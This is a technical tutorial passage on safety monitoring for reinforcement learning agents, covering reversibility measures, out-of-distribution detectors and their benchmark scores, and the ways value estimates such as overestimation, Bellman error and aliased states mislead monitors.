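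| Event | Unreachability, γ = 1 | Unreachability, γ = 0.99 | Relative reachability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot breaks one vase | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Robot breaks ten vases | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Robot drives down the ramp | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking ten vases than for breaking one, but the penalty isn't proportional to the number broken. The first vase accounts for half of the possible loss and the tenth for about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this. With discounting, the unreachability penalty for the ramp is almost as large as for a broken vase, although the robot can undo the ramp completely.

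Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the states with a set of reward functions and measures the average change in the best achievable value across this set. An action that leaves every state reachable but makes some harder to reach would not affect relative reachability with γ = 1, but would change attainable utility if the reward functions reflect that difficulty. The version with absolute differences counts gains as well as losses, so a monitor using it would also detect when an agent acquires new abilities.

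Krakovna and colleagues compared the three measures as penalties in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent can reach the goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push the box to the side. After either push, the agent is on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position. Unreachability was therefore 1 in both cases, and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability or attainable utility as the penalty, it nearly always took the longer route.

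The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. When the baseline was the starting state, the meal counted as a loss of reachable states, so agents using either of the two finer measures took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. A monitor with the same baseline would flag changes the agent had not caused. Comparing the current state with the result of doing nothing on the last step solved the problem in this grid. But if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a loss by comparison.

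Computing any of these measures exactly is infeasible for most robots. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is 100 million values for 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a representative sample of states instead.

### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility by training a classifier to predict which of two events from a recorded run came first, so it doesn't need to compute distances. The order is easy to predict in a film of a vase breaking, but not in one of someone pacing up and down. If the classifier is nearly certain that one event precedes the other, the actions between them are probably irreversible. If its output is close to 0.5, the events occur in both orders, and the agent can probably go back. The method requires no labels or definition of failure, and it can detect that breaking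 the vase is irreversible even if the task reward doesn't depend on the vase.

However, the classifier learns only the order in which events occurred in the data, which may not be the only order possible. If a delivery robot always drives from A to B and a person then carries it back, the recordings contain only one order, even if the road is flat and the robot could drive back. The classifier's output therefore depends on the policy that collected the data, as in contrastive learning.

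*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for comparing events only within a fixed window, which can hide a longer way back. With a 100-step window, the ramp in the example would look irreversible, because the return to the top takes 300 steps and the top would always come before the bottom within the window. The paper also objects to using a single threshold for all states, which engineers have to retune for each environment. It instead proposes keeping a running estimate of reversibility from the agent's own experience.

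### Rarely visited or many steps away

A low visit count doesn't mean that a state is many steps away, though the two are easy to confuse. A warehouse robot may drive to a loading bay 400 steps away on every shift but never enter the storeroom next to its charging station. The storeroom is unfamiliar to the robot, but the bay is harder to reach in the sense of taking more steps.

When data are scarce, several of the methods above mistake states the agent has not yet found a path to for unreachable ones. QRL estimates a large distance between states unless a recorded path connects them, and ReQRL treats the edge of the visited area as a barrier. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues start by assuming that every state is unreachable from every other and revise this only when the agent finds a path. An ordinary network trained only on goals that the agent reached can make the opposite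 error and estimate a short distance to an unreachable state.

Recorded runs give only an upper bound on the distance between two states. If a robot in a deterministic environment once got from A to B in 40 steps, the distance from A to B is at most 40. More runs can't prove that it is at least 40, because an untried route may be shorter. The trip to B also gives no information about the distance back to A. We can therefore be confident that a state is recoverable after a few successful returns, but a large estimated return distance may be due to either the terrain or a lack of data.

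The agent can settle some of these cases by trying the route. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the estimated distance between two states is short but no short path is on record, the agent should test whether they really are close. This is easy when the doubtful route leads to the storeroom. But if the doubt is about the way back from a state the robot has never entered, the robot has to enter that state before it can find out whether it can return.

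## Separating dangerous states from unfamiliar ones

Before a robot tries a route back that may fail, it helps to know how uncertain its value estimate is. Separately trained value networks tend to give similar estimates where they have all had plenty of data and different estimates where they have had none. Value-based anomaly detection uses these differences to flag states whose value estimates are uncertain, whether or not those estimates are low.

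### Five estimates of one probability

Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that a robot will recover from its current state. In one state they output 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.08. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is only 0.014, so this is a known danger, provided the networks have learned from relevant data. In another state they output 0.90, 0.10, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.95. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.38. These estimates vary widely because the networks haven't learned what happens there, so the mean doesn't show that the robot has an even chance of recovery.

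When the chance of recovery really is even, the five estimates should agree closely. If a robot has been on the same icy ramp hundreds of times and got off it half the time, they might be 0.49, 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.51. Nobody can predict the outcome of the next attempt, but the probability is well known. Uncertainty that comes from chance in the environment is called aleatoric. More data cannot reduce it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance.

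For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the two kinds add up exactly. If pᵢ is the estimate of network i and p̄ is the mean of the estimates, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The first term on the right is the networks' estimate of the part due to chance, and the second is the disagreement between their predictions.

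| State | Mean | Total | Chance | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.0002 |
| Icy ramp | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0002 |
| Unknown state | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.145 |

The ramp and the unknown state have the same total spread of possible outcomes, so a monitor that measures only that spread cannot tell them apart.

Whether differences in outcome count as chance also depends on what the agent measures. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor et al., 2020) gives the example of predicting how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. If the data leave out speed, the differences in distance look random no matter how many cars are observed. If the data include speed but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic, and data on faster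 cars would remove it.

A low or high mean can occur with low or high disagreement, and each combination calls for a different response.

| Five estimates of recovery | Mean | Disagreement | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96, 0.92 | High | Low | Carry on |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.98, 0.92 | High | High | Slow down, stay within reach of familiar states and collect data |
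| 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08 | Low | Low | Hand over to the recovery policy, or stop and call a person |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.02, 0.08 | Low | High | Back away as from a danger, but have someone check before recording the state as irrecoverable |

The unknown state's mean of 0.50 is neither "low" nor "high". This is typical when estimates disagree strongly, because estimates of a probability can only differ widely if their mean is well away from 0 and 1. With a mean of 0.02, for instance, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.14.

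If the two numbers are merged into one cautious score, such as the mean minus two standard deviations, the person who answers an alarm cannot tell whether the robot needs rescuing or needs more data. The known danger scores 0.07 and the unknown state −0.26, so both fall below an alarm threshold of 0.2. The pessimistic rule for early aborts has the same drawback, because the lowest estimate is below 0.1 in both states.

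### Early tests with value networks

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) tried the idea on a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, with a wall between its two halves. The agent learned to walk from a random square on the left to a random goal on the right. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. The researchers then put the starting squares on the right and the goals on the left, which produced states new to the agent, and compared the uncertainty of its value estimates in the two versions.

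Two kinds of network provided the uncertainty estimates. A bootstrap network has ten output heads on top of shared hidden layers. Each recorded step trains each head with a probability of 0.2, so the heads learn from different data, and the variance of their outputs is the uncertainty. One version also adds the output of a fixed random network, which training can compensate for only where there are data. A dropout network has a single value output and switches off some of its neurons at random on each pass. The uncertainty is the variance of its outputs over ten passes on the same state. The basic version switches off 5% of neurons, while a version called concrete dropout learns the rate.

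With the bootstrap networks, uncertainty in the training grid fell as the agent gathered data and stayed lower than in the mirrored grid throughout the 10,000 training episodes. With dropout, uncertainty in the training grid sometimes rose during training and at some points exceeded that in the mirrored grid. The 2019 study shows these results in averaged curves and gives no detection scores.

In their 2020 study, Sedlmeier and colleagues again trained on a single version of the grid, then shifted the start area to the right and the goal area to the left, one column at a time. In LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing, they moved the landing pad progressively further from its training area. They classified a state as unfamiliar if its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. The table gives the study's F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that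 are correct with the share of unfamiliar samples detected. A perfect score is 1.

| Uncertainty estimate | Grid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap networks | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap uncertainty scores rose as the environment moved away from the training version, and higher scores coincided with lower returns. Dropout showed neither pattern. In one comparison on the grid, its uncertainty fell sharply from the second shift to the third, although the agent was doing worse.

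The lowest bootstrap score, 0.674, is for the grid shifted by one column. This score is hard to interpret because all samples from that grid counted as unfamiliar, even though 64% of its combinations of start and goal columns also occur in training. A detector that correctly recognised these as familiar would score lower. The F1 score also depends on the share of samples that are unfamiliar. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 if half the samples are unfamiliar and 0.947 if 90% are. Agents that get lost in a changed environment may produce longer runs, and so more unfamiliar samples, which would raise the scores for large shifts.

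Basic dropout uses a fixed rate, so the random variation in the network's output need not shrink as data accumulate, and the network can look uncertain about a state that appeared thousands of times in training. The 2019 paper cites this argument to explain why basic dropout failed. Concrete dropout should have avoided the problem by lowering its rate, but it did no better. In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested an explanation from research on image classification, where the thinned-out copies of a dropout network varied less than separately trained networks and had less capacity. Bootstrap heads start from different weights and learn from different data, so their outputs can differ more where data are missing.

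Ensembles don't always outperform other methods, though. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of two simple control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. On CartPole with a longer pole, an ensemble had a mean AUC of 0.883 over five trials, and its best trial reached 0.993. On Pendulum, the ensemble's mean AUC was only about 0.57 to 0.60, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for dropout. This comparison is loose because the two methods' results come from different changes to the physics.

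Their benchmark also uses only changed environments in which the trained agent fails. This makes the test relevant to safety, but it leaves out unfamiliar situations that the agent handles well, so a detector could raise an alarm in all of them without lowering its score.

### Detectors that use no value estimate

Many agents choose actions with a separate policy network, and its behaviour might also reveal an unfamiliar state. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, use the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

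H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The policy's entropy, H, is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely and 0.17 when one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Training should lower the entropy in familiar states, so high entropy should indicate an unfamiliar one.

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They trained each policy on four levels and then tested it on new ones. Of 40 policies, 8 learned the game well enough to include. The trained policy's entropy had a median AUC of 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 to 0.69 of three general-purpose detectors fitted to the game images. Surprisingly, the entropy of the same policy after its first update did best, at 0.74. They suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later keeps those that matter for playing. If so, the early success has little to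 do with the idea behind the method, because the policy has hardly become decisive after one update.

Policy entropy is also an unreliable sign of danger. In a dead end, every action is equally useless, so training doesn't favor any of them, and entropy can be high even in a state the agent has visited often. Entropy can also be low when the policy strongly favors an action that leads into a trap.

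Another approach compares the network's internal features with those it produced in ordinary operation. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, reduce it to 50 numbers, and fit a bell-shaped distribution for each action. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new state is from the nearest of these distributions, in units that account for normal variation:

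M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

f(s) are the state's features, and μ_c and Σ_c are their mean and covariance for action c. If two features vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to M for the first feature and 100 for the second. A robust version computes the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data, so that a few odd states can't distort them.

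Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on six Atari games, using equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some of the abnormal images came from a different game, a difference a person would notice at once.

| Game the agent knows | Source of abnormal images | Ordinary distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
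| Breakout | SpaceInvaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| Asterix | SpaceInvaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| FishingDerby | Tutankham | 50.4% | 62.0% |
| Tutankham | Enduro | 99.1% | 94.9% |

The robust version was usually much better, but part of its advantage may come from flagging more states of every kind. On Enduro, its accuracy was 95.9% for five of the six kinds of abnormal image, probably because it flagged every abnormal image and about 8% of the normal ones. The ordinary version's best score on that game was 99.4%, so in that case it flagged at most 1.2% of the normal images.

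The failure on Asterix shows a limit of any detector that uses a network's own features. The policy network learns to keep information that is useful for choosing actions. If it discards the details that distinguish two games, no distance computed from those features can recover them.

### Temporal-difference error as surprise

Unfamiliar and unexpected are different things. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) illustrates this with a game in which a player predicts the next card. If every card so far has been new, another new card is novel but not surprising, and a repeated card is surprising but not novel. Disagreement among value networks is a sign of novelty. The temporal-difference error measures surprise, as the gap between the value of a state and its one-step update:

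δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Learning algorithms reduce the temporal-difference error during training, and a monitor can keep computing it at every step afterwards, as long as it receives the reward. *DeepADMR* (2023) proposes this for routing messages among moving radios. The error should stay small in conditions like those of training, so a large one suggests that the next state or the reward differs from what the agent learned to expect.

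The temporal-difference error δ detects sudden changes in expected return. With γ = 1 and a reward only for reaching the goal, state F from the first example has a value of 1 under the careful policy. If a gust of wind blows the robot from F into a trap, δ is −1. The error can also detect changed dynamics, such as when a worn motor leaves the robot in a worse state than usual.

However, the size of δ doesn't measure harm. State D has a value of 0.135. If the robot's risky step succeeds, δ is +0.865. If the robot falls into the trap, δ is only −0.135, because the value was already low. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors average to zero when the values are exact (0.135 × 0.865 − 0.865 × 0.135). A monitor that uses only the size of δ would therefore give a stronger alarm for the success than for the fall. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) found a related pattern in Ant, a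 simulated four-legged robot, where large errors coincided with large rewards, both positive and negative. Keeping the sign of δ helps by separating the fall from the success, but the error for the fall is still only −0.135.

The error also misses several kinds of trouble:

- A robot in a familiar dead-end moves from one state with a recovery value of 0 to another, so δ stays at 0.
- If the value falls from 0.9 to 0.4 over 50 steps, each error is only −0.01, which is easily lost in noise. Adding up the errors would reveal the decline, because with γ = 1 and no rewards they sum to the total change in V.
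- If the network wrongly assigns 0.9 to every state on a slope that leads to a crash, δ is 0 all the way down and becomes −0.9 at the crash itself.

### Detectors and benchmarks since 2025

The scores from 2019 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, and much of the later work has moved away from value estimates. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 method called PEDM as the state of the art. PEDM trains an ensemble to predict the next state from the current state and action, and flags steps where the prediction is wrong. The detector introduced in *DEEDEE* needs no such model. For each sensor, it computes the average of recent readings and the similarity between the latest reading and those before it, then checks whether this pair of numbers is unusual. An earlier detector used 794 numbers for the same purpose. *DEEDEE* reports that its detector uses about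 600 times less computation than strong earlier detectors and is about 5 percentage points more accurate on average.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, including noisy sensors, delayed observations, a stuck engine control and altered dynamics. None of the detectors uses the agent's value estimates. The ensemble in the table measures disagreement among models that predict the next state.

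| Detector | Mean AUC over nine faults | Mean delay before alarm, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density of familiar states | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |

Noise and missing readings were easy to detect, with AUCs above 0.99 for the best detector. The hardest fault altered the lander's movement only when the main engine fired, and the best AUC for it was 0.636. PEDM was the best overall at distinguishing faulty steps from normal ones, but it was very slow to raise an alarm. A run without an alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, the full length of the fault. PEDM was slow because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score seen in normal validation data. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, it would also flag 38% of normal steps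 on average.

Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault can overstate how well it detects the fault, because some detectors' scores rise late in a run even when nothing is wrong. In the benchmark, all faults began at step 166. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs drift apart, had an AUC of 0.901 when its scores after that step were compared with those before. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal runs at the same step, its AUC dropped to 0.539, hardly better than chance. A task value would have the same problem, because it changes over any normal run. With γ = 0.95, the value of an agent walking from F to the goal rises from 0.13 to 1 without any fault. The benchmark results come from one environment and one trained policy, so the detectors could well rank differently on another robot.

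Small departures from normal are the hardest to detect. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied the lander's movements by 1.15, PEDM's AUC was only 0.61, and it rose to 0.93 at a factor of 2.2. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found a similar trend for unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning. Its method measures how badly a generative model reconstructs an action and raises an alarm if the error exceeds that of 99% of familiar samples. The AUC rose with the amount of noise added to the actions and reached 1.0 at the highest level. Slow motor wear is therefore hard to detect in its early stages, when the changes are still small.

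### Shared errors, harmless novelty and familiar danger

Networks can agree and still be wrong. If a robot has only ever driven on dry floors, its networks may not distinguish an icy ramp from a dry one, and all of them may output 0.95. The risk is greater with bootstrap heads that share their hidden layers, because if those layers don't represent the ice, all ten heads receive the same input as on a dry floor. Separate networks can also make the same mistake if they learn from the same data. In the hospital records, if doctors withdrew care from every patient with a certain condition, any number of networks could agree that the condition is hopeless.

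Novelty is often harmless. Freshly painted walls are unfamiliar to a warehouse robot, but it can drive past them as usual. If the robot meets 100 unfamiliar states in a shift and two of them are dangerous, a perfect novelty detector raises 98 alarms for harmless states. A useful detector would distinguish unfamiliar states that the policy can handle from those it can't. Sedlmeier and colleagues name this as an open problem in their work on policy entropy, where their test labelled both kinds as unfamiliar.

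Familiar states can also be dangerous. In the Life-Gate grid, an agent can visit the dead-end squares as often as any others, so after enough training its networks would all assign them low values. A detector based on disagreement between the networks would miss these squares, and only their low values would indicate the danger. Tests can hide this weakness because a competent agent avoids dangerous states, which makes them rare in its later data and therefore unfamiliar. This overlap between dangerous and unfamiliar states disappears when engineers deliberately train on failures, as Recovery RL does, because the critic's uncertainty becomes a worse indicator of danger as it learns about the dangerous states.

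## How the estimates go wrong

Several networks can produce the same wrong value because they all learned it in the same way. Many of these shared errors have a predictable direction. Some make an irrecoverable state look recoverable, and others cause false alarms in states the agent could easily leave.

### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose an agent is in a dead end with 25 available actions, and value measures the chance of recovery. Every action's true value is 0, but the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Q-learning, the usual way to estimate V\*, takes the highest of the 25 estimates as the value of the state. That maximum averages about 0.20, so the agent appears to have a one-in-five chance of recovery, even though the errors for the individual actions average zero.

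The error can grow as it spreads backwards. The algorithm uses the 0.20 as the target for actions that lead into this state. If those actions' estimates have new errors of the same size, their maximum averages 0.39. With γ = 1, the estimate for a state five steps from certain failure would reach 0.98.

A safety critic that estimates the lowest achievable risk has the same problem in reverse, because the lowest of 25 noisy risk estimates is about 0.20 too low. Both errors make dangerous states look safer than they are. A critic for a fixed policy averages over that policy's actions, so it avoids this bias until someone trains the policy to exploit the critic's output.

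*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that errors of any kind can produce the bias. It proves that if m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the dead-end with 25 actions, this lower bound is 0.02. The typical bias is much larger and grows with the number of actions. For independent errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, it is ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), or 0.33ε for two actions and 0.92ε for 25.

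Van Hasselt and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns for DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on six Atari games. The predictions ended up well above the returns that the trained agent earned. In two games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores dropped when they began. A recovery estimate can be checked in the same way, by collecting states where the predicted chance of recovery is about 0.20 and counting how often the agent recovers from them.

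Fatemi and colleagues point out that overestimation makes their sepsis monitor raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. Their median rule avoids the upward bias, but the median would stay near 0 even if one of the 25 actions were certain to save the agent.

Double Q-learning deals with the bias more selectively. It trains two Q-functions on different data, uses one to select an action and takes that action's value from the other:

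target = r + γ Q₂(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

In the dead end, Q₁ selects an action only because it overestimates that action's value. Q₂'s error for the same action is as likely to be negative as positive, so Q₂'s estimate averages 0. The table gives the average estimates for three states, with the same errors as before.

| State | True best value | Maximum | Median | Double estimate |
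|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 actions are hopeless | 0 | 0.20 | about 0 | 0 |
| One action always saves the agent | 1 | 1.00 | about 0 | 1.00 |
| One action saves it 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.21 | about 0 | 0.02 |

The maximum is almost the same for the first and third states. The double estimate is accurate for the first two states but too low for the third, because the useful action has the highest Q₁ value only about a fifth of the time. Double Q-learning can therefore avoid missing a dangerous state but wrongly flag a safe one.

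*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this underestimate can persist. In its example, staying in a state earns 1.1 per step, while leaving it earns 1 per step for ever. With γ = 0.99, the state is worth 110 to an agent that stays and 100 to one that leaves. If the estimates have random errors of up to 1, the expected update leaves the correct value of 110 unchanged, but it does the same to values of about 101.2 and 100.2. At 100.2, the errors make leaving look better 38% of the time, and 100.2 is the true value of a policy that leaves that often. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimisation, where learning can slow down without stopping for good.

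In practice, the two estimators are also rarely independent. Double DQN, the version that Fatemi and colleagues used, takes a slightly older copy of the same network as its second estimator, and the copy shares most of the original's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method, which trains two Q-functions that share hidden layers, overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and learned better in 47.

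With two completely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain in the overall game score over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance in the 11 games tested. The shared version took 11% longer to run than Double DQN, and the version with separate networks took 25% longer.

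### Actions missing from the data

An algorithm that learns from fixed records can't correct an overestimate by trying the action, as an exploring agent can. Taking the maximum over estimated values also makes it favour the actions whose values are most inflated. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the underlying problem extrapolation error, which occurs when the Bellman update uses the value of an action that is rare or absent in the data.

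A network trained on recorded data can estimate an action's value wrongly for three reasons. The records may contain nothing similar to the action. They may also contain too few outcomes to show the true probabilities, as when a treatment that saves half of all patients happens to save the only three who received it. Finally, training gives most weight to situations that are common in the records but may be rare under the policy whose value the network should estimate.

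Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same stream of data, which only the first agent's actions produced. The second agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's remained stable. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million recorded steps of an expert performing the task. It soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, because it overestimated their values, and it failed to learn the task.

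A steady rise in predicted values without a matching rise in returns is a warning sign of overestimation. But when a policy is learned from hospital records, nobody can run it to measure its returns. Fujimoto and colleagues reduce overestimation by restricting the policy to actions similar to those in the data. The resulting values can't show whether an untried treatment would save a patient.

Conservative Q-learning keeps the unusual actions but lowers their values. In outline, it minimises

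Bellman error + α × (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. As the review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the Bellman error holds the values of recorded actions in place, so the penalty mainly lowers those of actions outside the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the resulting value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value. The bound applies to the policy's average over actions. The estimate for a single common action can still be too high, which matters to a monitor that flags individual treatments.

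Whether a low estimate is cautious depends on the reward. Suppose a network gives an untried action a value of 0.5 and the penalty lowers it to 0.2. If the value is the chance of recovery, the action now looks more dangerous, and any error is likely to be a false alarm. The same holds for dead-end discovery, where failure counts as −1. But if the value is the chance of failure, the action now looks safer, and the error is likely to be a missed danger. Adding the standard penalty to a safety critic that estimates the chance of failure would therefore make it less cautious. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty in their critic for this reason.

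Caution costs most where a good action is rare. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the gap between the conservative value and the true one depends on how far the policy π departs from the recorded behaviour π_β, as measured by

Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_β(a|s))² / π_β(a|s)

If the policy always chooses an action that makes up a share p of the records, this equals (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for an action taken half the time and 99 for one taken 1% of the time. A treatment that usually works but that doctors seldom give could therefore look like a mistake. The paper also shows that conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random actions in the data rose.

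### Consistent but wrong

Engineers often judge a value network by its Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Apart from its sign, this is the average temporal-difference error for a state and action. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, and γ is below 1, all the values are correct. However, *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman error does not guarantee nearly correct values.

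Let Δ be the value error, the estimate minus the true value. The Bellman error is then

ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[ Δ(s′, a′) ]

so errors with the same sign largely cancel out. With γ = 0.99, if every estimate is 1 too high, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the Bellman error has an average size of 1. A network whose estimates are all 100 too high also has a Bellman error of 1. In general, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

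With γ = 1, as in dead-end discovery, a constant error cancels at every step except the last. If every estimate is 0.3 too high, the error shows up only in transitions into a final outcome.

Gaps in the data can also leave value estimates wrong even when they satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose that a robot slides from state s₀ to state s₁ without receiving a reward, and the recording stops there. If the network gives s₀ a value of C and s₁ a value of C/γ, the recorded step satisfies the equation exactly, whatever C is. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the robot will recover. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data leave out a step that the policy might later take.

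To see how much this matters, they estimated the values of expert policies for five simulated robots using two methods. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both sides of the equation. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the next state's value fixed while it updates the current one, so it can't reduce the error by moving the target. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are percentages of the average true value. A noise level of 0.1 means that the robot that collected the data took a random action 10% of the time and that its other actions were slightly perturbed.

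| Data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own runs | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 633.68 | 9% |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

An engineer who chose the network with the lower Bellman error would have picked the worse one every time. At a noise level of 0.5, that network's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than the other's, but its value error was six times larger. The two methods were closer on the expert's own runs, where the data contain the relevant steps.

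The Bellman error can still help track a single training process, because on the policy's own runs it correlated strongly with value error among networks trained by the same method. Fitted Q-evaluation is sensitive to training settings because it needs the network to generalise well to missing actions while the network is still learning.

A more reliable check is to let runs finish and compare each prediction with the outcome. This requires many runs when failures are rare, and letting failures happen can cause harm. To measure a 5% risk from one state with a standard error of one percentage point, an engineer would need about 475 runs.

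### Values for an old policy

The outcomes must also come from the current policy. During training, a policy can change faster than its critic. Suppose a robot learns to drive faster, and its risk of failure in one corner rises steadily from 5% to 35% over ten rounds of training. If the critic closes a fifth of the gap after each round, its estimate at the end is only 24%. An alarm set at 30% would not go off. If the robot were becoming more careful instead, the same delay would produce false alarms.

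Learning algorithms introduce some delay on purpose. They reuse old experience and compute targets from an older copy of the network, because targets that change at every step make training unstable. In Nagarajan and colleagues' method, the copy is updated once every 60,000 game steps. They note that a single update to the network can change the agent's behaviour considerably. Scores fell when they doubled the number of updates per game step, and they suggest that the data then came from more, and older, policies. They measured scores and overestimation, but not how far the values lagged behind.

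Lag is easy to recognise if an engineer can freeze the policy and let the critic keep learning from new runs. An error caused by lag then shrinks, while one caused by missing sensor information remains. This test requires extra runs that don't improve the policy. The engineer also has to repeat it after every later change to the policy, even one that improves average performance, because the new version may handle some states worse.

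### States that look the same

The two hazards in REVERSAL-BENCH have identical geometry, but the agent can escape from only one of them. Suppose that they look the same to a robot's camera, and that 90 of 100 recorded visits were to the weaker hazard, from which the robot always escaped. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn the average outcome and estimate a 0.90 chance of escape for both. The true chance is 1 in the weaker hazard and 0 in the other, where the high estimate gives no warning that the robot is trapped.

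Comparing the networks does not reveal the error, because they have all had plenty of data and all output about 0.90. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Fujimoto and colleagues cite Sutton and Barto's result that the data may not be enough to determine the true Bellman error when different states share one representation.

Repeating runs from the same physical state reveals the problem. Every attempt succeeds in one hazard and fails in the other, whereas about 90% would succeed in either if the outcome were a matter of luck. The average also becomes wrong if the mix of hazards changes. In a building where both are equally common, the robot would escape only half of the time, but the network would still output 0.90.

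The usual remedy is to give the network more information, from another sensor or from recent history. A few steps of motion would show how strongly the hazard pulls, but only once the robot is inside it. Longer histories also need more data. If a sensor has ten possible readings, the network has ten cases to learn with single readings and up to a thousand with sequences of three.

Even a state built from a patient's history can hide how likely the patient is to survive. Fatemi and colleagues train their state network to predict the next measurements, and two patients might have similar measurements for the next four hours but very different chances of survival. The network could then give them nearly identical states, and no value network trained on those states could tell them apart.

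### The wrong outcome

An accurate value estimate can also be useless as a warning if the reward measures something other than success. For example, a delivery robot might get a reward of 1 when its tray is empty, because its designer assumed that an empty tray means a delivered parcel. If a parcel starts to slide off as the robot turns, the value correctly rises towards 1 because the tray is about to be empty, even though the delivery is failing.

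Comparing the value with the stated reward cannot reveal this mistake. People find it only when they look at high-value runs and see that the task failed. The designer could reward a scan by the recipient instead, but such signals are usually harder to collect and arrive later.

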